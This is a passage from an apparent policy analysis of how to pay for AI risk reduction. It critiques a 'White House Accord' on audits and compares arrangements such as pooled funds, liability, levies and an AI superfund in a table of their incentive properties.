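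The Accord doesn't pay companies for doing more than their rivals, and the only penalty for doing less is embarrassment. Based on Gan's model, audits may reduce risk without weakening the reasons to race. The Accord does say that turning these steps into law may make sense later, which would at least bind developers that didn't sign.

### Comparing the arrangements

Only arrangements that reward measured reductions in risk come close to equalising the marginal cost of reducing risk across developers. Arrangements that don't measure risk are easier to run, but most of them do not change each developer's own safeguards.

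| Arrangement | Does it tend to equalise marginal cost? | Does it separate payment from work? | Does it need measured risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled research fund | Only among the projects it funds | Yes | No |
| Shared residual liability | Only if rivals pay for or demand safety work where it is cheapest | Partly, because rivals pay for damage but not automatically for prevention | Yes in principle, though the proposed formula uses size |
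| Mutual with discounts for risk removed | Yes, under full cover | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on compute, electricity or revenue | No | Only if the money buys safety work | No |
| Levy on revenue that pays for risk removed | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| AI superfund | No | Yes, but it pays for repair instead of prevention | It needs to know who caused the harm |
| Fee on cooperation deals | No | Yes | Yes, including the cost of a catastrophe |
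| White House Accord | No | No | No, because auditors check controls |
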